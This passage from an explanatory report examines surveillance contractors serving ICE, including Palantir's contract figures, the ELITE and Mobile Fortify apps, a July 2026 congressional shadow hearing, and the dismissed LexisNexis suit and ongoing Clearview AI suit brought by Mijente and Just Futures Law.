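The Palantir figures are also hard to reconcile. The fact sheet values the company's multi-year ICE contract at up to $176.5 million, but Akram-Boshar reports that ICE awarded Palantir slightly more, $178 million, in 2025 and 2026 alone. The second figure must include other contracts or count something else. Palantir has also received over $1.8 billion from across the federal government since January 2025. Unzueta includes a $1 billion DHS agreement in that total, while Akram-Boshar describes the agreement as coming afterward. It lets ICE and CBP buy Palantir's tools without competitive bidding. Because the agreement permits future orders, its value should not be added to money already spent.

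Most of the report's argument is about political influence. The report says DHS helps create the products it later buys, through a billion-dollar incubator that funds research and partnerships with companies. In an interview with Dean Jackson, published in *ICE and the Architecture of Authoritarianism* (Jackson, 2026), Aizeki said that Palantir and SpaceX accounted for almost a third of the 2025 lobbying spending the researchers examined. She also said that a former Anduril employee was now both chief information officer and chief AI officer at DHS, and still held half a million dollars in Anduril stock. In 2024, the chief AI officer could waive the safeguards on DHS's tools. If Aizeki is right, this is a serious conflict of interest, though it doesn't show that the official steered a contract to Anduril.

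### The fact sheet

The five-page fact sheet sorts the technology into ten categories: data brokers, companies that analyze their data, social media monitoring, facial recognition, license plate readers, phone hacking, location tracking, skip tracing, monitoring apps, and border towers and drones. Shah told Jackson that González explains the system by following the data from the companies that collect it to those that turn it into lists of targets. #NoTechForICE offers the fact sheet and the full report on a page that also invites readers to join the campaign.

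Some entries describe a tool in enough detail for an organizer to recognize it in use. ELITE, a Palantir app, maps possible deportation targets and gives each person's address a "confidence score." Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services. Mobile Fortify lets an agent photograph someone's face on the street and compare it with hundreds of millions of government records. According to the fact sheet, ICE officials consider a match definitive, even when a birth certificate shows that the person is a US citizen.

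Court cases provide some evidence of use that contracts don't. In a lawsuit over warrantless arrests in Portland, Oregon, ICE officers testified that they used both apps. Agents use ELITE much like Google Maps, to see how many people with an "immigration nexus" may be in an area. Any past contact with immigration officials could count as a nexus. In another suit, Illinois and Chicago allege that agents had used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times since June 2025. The fact sheet lists no price for Mobile Fortify, so a ranking of tools by contract value would omit it, even though it may affect far more people in US cities than Anduril's towers do.

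### The July 2026 shadow hearing

Representatives Delia Ramirez of Illinois and Hank Johnson of Georgia, both Democrats, used the report's full title for a congressional shadow hearing in July 2026. Members of Congress, usually from the minority party, hold shadow hearings outside the formal committee process. At these hearings they can invite witnesses and publish testimony, but they cannot subpoena a company's chief executive or contracts.

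The hearing almost certainly took place on July 14. *Ramirez, Johnson Host Oversight Hearing on the Threat to Democracy* (2026), from Rep. Delia Ramirez's office, is dated July 15 and places the hearing "yesterday." Franzblau's *Hearing on ICE use of Technology and Personal Data* (2026) also gives July 14. However, Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE's Capacity for Abuse* (2026) gives July 15.

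Shah and Unzueta testified alongside Jesse Franzblau of the National Immigrant Justice Center, Minneapolis attorney Bruce Nestor and Illinois state senator Graciela Guzmán. All five criticized ICE, and no company or DHS official was on the witness list. The hearing brought the report's findings before members of Congress, but nobody there was in a position to dispute the figures or explain the contracts. Witnesses urged Congress to use its real subpoena power to question technology executives.

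They wanted different things from Congress. Shah asked for oversight, transparency and a way to halt contracts that agencies award without competition or publish only in redacted form. Unzueta wanted Congress to investigate the companies and defund the agencies. Franzblau's proposals included narrower steps, such as a freeze on new contracts and barriers to stop DHS from using other agencies' data. Ramirez went furthest among the hosts, ending *Opening Statement* with a call to abolish ICE and dismantle DHS.

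By Franzblau's account, however, ICE and CBP still had about $100 billion of the $140 billion Congress gave them in 2025, and Congress approved another $70 billion on June 9, five weeks before the hearing.

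## Lawsuits against LexisNexis and Clearview AI

Mijente and JFL have also sued to stop two of the companies. They lost their Illinois suit against LexisNexis Risk Solutions in 2024, without a trial. Clearview AI has tried and failed to end their California suit against it, but more than five years after the suit began, no court has decided whether the company broke the law.

| | LexisNexis | Clearview AI |
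|---|---|---|
| Filed | August 16, 2022, in Cook County | March 8, 2021, in Alameda County; refiled April 22 |
| Plaintiffs | Three Chicago-area activists, Mijente, Organized Communities Against Deportations | Four activists, Mijente, NorCal Resist |
| Counsel | JFL, Legal Action Chicago, Nick Larry Law | JFL, BraunHagey & Borden |
| Defendants | LexisNexis Risk Solutions | Clearview and four California law enforcement agencies |
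| Claims | Consumer fraud, intrusion upon seclusion, unjust enrichment, declaratory relief | Misappropriation of likeness, invasion of privacy under the state constitution, unfair competition |
| Remedy sought | Damages for the individuals, and an order against collecting and selling data without consent | An order against the practices |
| Result | Judge dismissed all claims in April 2024; plaintiffs ended the case in May | Clearview lost its motions in November 2022 and its appeal in May 2025 |

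The details of counsel come from *Ramirez v. LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2024), by the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, and *Renderos et al v Clearview et al (Facial Recognition Surveillance)*, by Just Futures Law.

### What was in the LexisNexis files

In 2019 someone stole the purse of Claudia Marchan Torres, one of the three individual plaintiffs in Illinois, and used her documents to empty her bank account. She then gave companies only the last four digits of her Social Security number. According to the *Complaint for Damages, Declaratory, and Injunctive Relief*, Accurint's report on her contained her full number. The report on Maria Fernanda Castellanos Ramirez listed the wrong Social Security number and linked her to a former partner she had not seen in 11 years.

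All three women had publicly criticized immigration enforcement, and they feared that ICE would use the files against them or people they knew. But their legal claims were mostly about LexisNexis collecting and selling the data, whoever bought it.

They argued that this was an unfair business practice under the Illinois Consumer Fraud Act. They also called it intrusion upon seclusion (prying into someone's private affairs) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). To show that the data was worth money, they cited a LexisNexis price schedule that listed a basic person search at $6.87 and a basic report at $13.73. They said LexisNexis should have paid for their consent or stopped selling the data.

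LexisNexis replied that it ran a lawful business that helped law enforcement, and that the plaintiffs were relying on a right to privacy that did not exist.

### Why the judge dismissed the LexisNexis case

The case moved from state to federal court, where Judge LaShonda Hunt dismissed all four counts on April 8, 2024, in *Ramirez et al v. LexisNexis Risk Solutions*. At this stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Hunt therefore did not determine how accurate Accurint is or how ICE uses it.

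Bloomberg Law's *LexisNexis Beats Suit on Sale of Consumer Data to ICE* (2024) correctly reported that the individual plaintiffs lacked standing under the consumer fraud law, but readers could easily misunderstand the term. Standing usually means that a plaintiff has suffered an injury of their own that a court can address. Hunt ruled only on an additional test in Illinois's consumer law, which is whether the plaintiff is a consumer or has a close enough connection to consumers.

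The plaintiffs had not bought anything from LexisNexis, so they argued that its conduct affected the whole market because it had a file on nearly everyone. Hunt answered that LexisNexis aimed its business at its 400,000 customers, and that the people in the files were not among them. She also found no broader threat to consumers like those in earlier cases, which involved counterfeit ball bearings in vehicles and contaminated animal feed. This reasoning is a serious obstacle to using the law against data brokers, since the people with the most to complain about are rarely customers.

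Even with standing, the consumer fraud claim would have failed. The plaintiffs had not shown an unfair practice or a financial loss.

They argued that LexisNexis's conduct was unfair because it undermined the Illinois TRUST Act and the Cook County and Chicago sanctuary policies. Hunt replied that none of these prohibits a company from making money from consumer data. The campaign had spent years showing that sanctuary policies did not cover data brokers, and this gap counted against it in court.

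Hunt also rejected the argument that people had no meaningful way to escape, because the complaint itself mentioned an opt-out. She compared the opt-out to the removal number on a junk fax. This seems like the weakest part of the opinion, because anyone who gets a junk fax knows about it, but most people do not know they are in Accurint. The plaintiffs also said that LexisNexis only had to consider removal requests, not grant them.

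Illinois law measures damages by the plaintiff's loss rather than the defendant's gain. The price list showed that LexisNexis could sell the data, but not that the three women lost money as a result. Anxiety and mental distress do not count as actual damage under this law.

The intrusion claim failed because the plaintiffs did not allege that LexisNexis had obtained the data unlawfully. In Illinois, the claim covers prying, not what someone later does with the information. Hunt relied on cases in which a company had received credit records, hospital data or yearbook photos from someone who already had them. She also followed Illinois decisions holding that names, addresses, phone numbers and even Social Security numbers are not private facts, though health problems and romantic interests can be.

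The unjust enrichment claim failed because it depended on the other claims, which had also failed. Hunt added that the plaintiffs had no better right to the value of the data than LexisNexis did. She cited a 1995 case in which American Express ranked cardholders by their spending and sold the results. The Illinois appeals court had held that one cardholder's information was worth little until the company combined it with other cardholders' information.

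The plaintiffs' main argument was that a dossier does more harm than the scattered records it comes from. Hunt treated compiling those records as the work that gave the data its value, and therefore as a reason for LexisNexis to keep the profits. Bird (2024), in *LexisNexis's Contract with ICE as Unjust Enrichment*, calls unjust enrichment an "often misunderstood and unpopular claim," but also sees it as an opportunity to get courts to clarify the doctrine.

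The request for declaratory relief added nothing to the other claims, so Hunt dismissed that too.

Mijente could probably have represented its roughly 175 members in Cook County if any of the claims had survived. An organization can sue for its members if, among other things, the court does not need each of them to take part. LexisNexis argued that every member's data would have to be examined separately. Hunt thought that was probably unnecessary, because Mijente and Organized Communities Against Deportations wanted only a declaration and an injunction, not damages.

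Hunt gave the plaintiffs until April 29 to file an amended complaint. In May 2024, for reasons that are unclear, they dismissed the case with prejudice, which prevents them from bringing the same claims again.

### How Clearview turns photos into faceprints

The Clearview case is about a different kind of data, photos of faces and the measurements taken from them. Clearview's software copies photos from websites such as Facebook, Twitter and Venmo, and records where it found them. An algorithm then converts the geometry of each face into a faceprint, a set of numbers that should be similar for any two photos of the same person. When a police officer uploads a picture of a stranger, the app makes a faceprint from it, searches for the closest matches and returns those photos with links to their source pages.

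SCOCAblog's *Using Proposition 11 to revive California's privacy right* reports that Clearview counts over 60 billion images in its database. Someone who never posts pictures can still be in it if a friend has posted a picture of them. A settlement in an earlier case generally limits Clearview to selling this version of the app to government agencies, and ICE is one of its customers.

The plaintiffs had supported Black Lives Matter, criticized ICE and the police online, or raised money for immigrants in detention. They said the app made it easy for the police to identify and retaliate against people like them, and that this discouraged political speech. They also said that making a faceprint without consent invaded privacy even if no one ever searched for it.

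The defendants moved the suit to federal court, where a judge in Chicago, at the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, was handling similar cases against Clearview from around the country. In October 2021 the plaintiffs asked to return the suit to California, and the judge agreed on March 23, 2022. By then she had ruled in the other cases, *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy*, that using people's private information without giving them a chance to consent was enough of an injury to sue over, and had let similar California claims go ahead.

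In California, El Segundo, one of the police defendants, won an early challenge in June 2022, but the court gave the plaintiffs permission to amend their complaint. Clearview then asked the court to end the case through a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss, and an anti-SLAPP motion, a request to strike a lawsuit early because it targets protected speech or petitioning on a public issue.

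### Is a face database protected speech?

California passed its anti-SLAPP law to stop people from using baseless suits to silence their critics, whether or not those critics are activists. Tech Policy Press' *Clearview AI Is Deploying a California Law Meant to Protect Activists* objects that Clearview was using the law against activists, and before they could question witnesses or gather evidence. Clearview's argument was better than this criticism suggests.

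The photos are already public. If a person recognizes someone in one and tells the police, that is speech. Clearview says it does much the same with software, by sorting photos and showing the police the results. On appeal, the plaintiffs did not seem to dispute that delivering search results could be speech. If a state can prohibit the analysis that produces those results, it can prevent the speech without banning it directly. Search engines also have to copy and index web pages before they can return links, so a broad ruling against Clearview could affect them too.

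On November 18, 2022, Judge Evelio Grillo of Alameda County Superior Court rejected both of Clearview's requests in *Steven Renderos et al vs. Clearview AI, Inc. et al* (2022). He separated the business into four activities: copying photos and information from the internet, analyzing the faces, keeping the database, and selling the information to law enforcement. He saw nothing unlawful in the copying or the sales to police. The claims mostly concerned the analysis and the database, which he held were not speech. If those two activities were illegal, lawful copying beforehand and a sale to police afterward would not make them legal.

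Grillo also found that the sale did not contribute to public debate. Crime is a public issue, but selling the police cars and uniforms to deal with it is not taking part in a discussion. He followed a California Supreme Court case about a company that sold advertisers confidential reports about websites. The reports touched on matters of public interest, but the company made them for profit and shared them only with its clients.

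Clearview's lawyer, Floyd Abrams, welcomed the finding that collecting public data is lawful. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric data privacy complaint against Clearview proceeds after motions rejected*, he said that other parts of the ruling conflicted with California law and the First Amendment, and that Clearview would appeal.

A three-judge panel rejected the appeal on May 22, 2025. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI data harvesting not protected speech, says California appeals court* quotes the plaintiffs' argument that delivering results to some customers was "a tail that cannot wag the dog" of collecting and storing faceprints. The judges largely agreed. Their main reason, quoted in MLex's *Clearview AI loses California anti-SLAPP appeal seeking to block privacy suit* (2025), was that Clearview had found no precedent for striking a claim about unprotected activity just because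 protected conduct comes after it.

The panel added that it would have ruled against Clearview even if the suit had been about the search results. Bloomberg Law (2025) reports that the judges considered the company's purpose commercial and noted that Clearview forbids customers to disclose the results publicly, even in court. That ban makes it hard to claim that the results contribute to public discussion.

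The opinion is unpublished, so plaintiffs in other California cases generally cannot cite it as precedent. Clearview also gained time by appealing, because the panel ruled two and a half years after Grillo did.

### What the California courts have not decided

In an anti-SLAPP motion, the defendant must first show that the claims arise from protected speech or petitioning. If it does, the plaintiff must show a probability of winning. Clearview failed the first step, so neither court considered how strong the plaintiffs' case was. Grillo did not decide that in his ruling on the demurrer either, because he assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. He also said that Clearview could argue later that any order against it must be narrow enough to satisfy the First Amendment.

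The constitutional privacy claim will be hard to win. Under a 1994 California Supreme Court decision, the plaintiffs must show a protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy, and an invasion serious enough to be an "egregious breach" of social norms. The court can then weigh their interest against Clearview's reasons, such as helping the police solve crimes. A SCOCAblog post that favors the plaintiffs reports that courts rejected 80 percent of such claims between 2009 and 2021. The expectation of privacy may be the hardest part to show, because many people posted the photos themselves. The plaintiffs' best answer is that someone who shares a picture with friends does not expect a company to turn it into a permanent means of identifying them.

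The last trial-court filing JFL lists is an amended complaint from December 16, 2022. SCOCAblog, writing after the appeal, describes the case as still in progress, and there is no known trial-court ruling since.

During the appeal, Clearview agreed to settle the national litigation in Chicago by giving the people it covered a 23 percent stake in the company. JFL lists a September 20, 2024, objection to the deal among its filings in the California case. This appears to be the *Objection of Joshua de Leon*, which cites the California appeal. The settlement had an obvious problem from the campaign's point of view, since people whose faces were in the database would profit if Clearview sold more searches. The judge approved the settlement in March 2025, but it did not stop the California suit, which the appeals court allowed to continue two months later.

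### Why the results differed

Clearview's demurrer and LexisNexis's motion to dismiss raised much the same question of whether the facts alleged, if true, would amount to illegal conduct. The stage each case had reached therefore does not mainly explain the different results. The 2025 appeal is a poor comparison because LexisNexis did not win on free speech grounds.

The LexisNexis plaintiffs cited *Brooks et al v. Thomson Reuters Corporation* (2021), in which people sued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California over dossiers much like Accurint's, with utility, vehicle and jail booking records. The judge in that case accepted that selling the dossiers without consent could be an unfair business practice, relying partly on the California constitution and the state's consumer privacy law. Hunt disregarded the decision because it interpreted California law. Grillo found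 it useful, though he did not agree with all of it.

The kind of data also mattered. Clearview creates a new faceprint from a photo, and Grillo could treat the faceprint as private even though the photo was not. LexisNexis combines records that Illinois courts had already called non-private. Illinois does have a biometric privacy law that lets people sue companies that scan their faces without consent, and biometric claims were at the center of the national litigation that Clearview settled. The state has no comparable law for a file of addresses and phone numbers.

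A more recent case against another data broker, Acxiom, shows that such files are still hard to challenge without a suitable law. Shelby Roberson and Christopher Johnson sued the company in Virginia in 2025. Acxiom says it has data on about 260 million people in the US. When Johnson asked for his file, he received 70 pages that covered his Social Security number, sleep quality and "assimilation level," and some of the information was wrong (Berman 2026, *Where Oh Where Did My Data Go*).

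The plaintiffs relied on two nearly identical Virginia laws, one civil and one criminal. Both prohibit using a person's "name, portrait, or picture" for advertising or trade without written consent (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). On March 25, 2026, Judge Rossie Alston dismissed the case with prejudice. Bloomberg Law's *Axciom Defeats Lawsuit Over Collection, Sale of Consumer Data* (2026) reports that he did not consider selling the data a use "for the purposes of trade" under these laws. He also held that the laws do not cover details such as addresses and birth dates, which are Acxiom's main product (Kim, *Acxiom Beats Consumers' Suit Over Data Sales, For Good*, 2026). Alston wrote that the allegations "troubled" him but did not amount to a claim under either law.

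Grillo had read California's rule on likenesses much more broadly. He thought it could cover a likeness that a company uses as raw material for its product, as well as one in an advertisement. That reading helps people whose photos Clearview used, but it is less useful to someone whose file contains no picture.

Data brokers do not always get privacy suits dismissed. In July 2025 a federal judge allowed privacy and wiretapping claims against LiveRamp to proceed, as Dinzeo (2025) reports in *LiveRamp must face claims it illegally compiled, sold consumer profiles*. The plaintiffs alleged that the company had tracked people itself, which goes further than buying and combining existing records.

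LexisNexis also settled a separate suit over how it advertised its background-check subscriptions, and a court gave final approval in March 2026. The company agreed to stop using the personal data of its Illinois users to market free trials, according to Bloomberg Law's *LexisNexis's Right-of-Publicity Settlement Wins Final Court Nod* (2026). The suit did not concern what LexisNexis sells to ICE.
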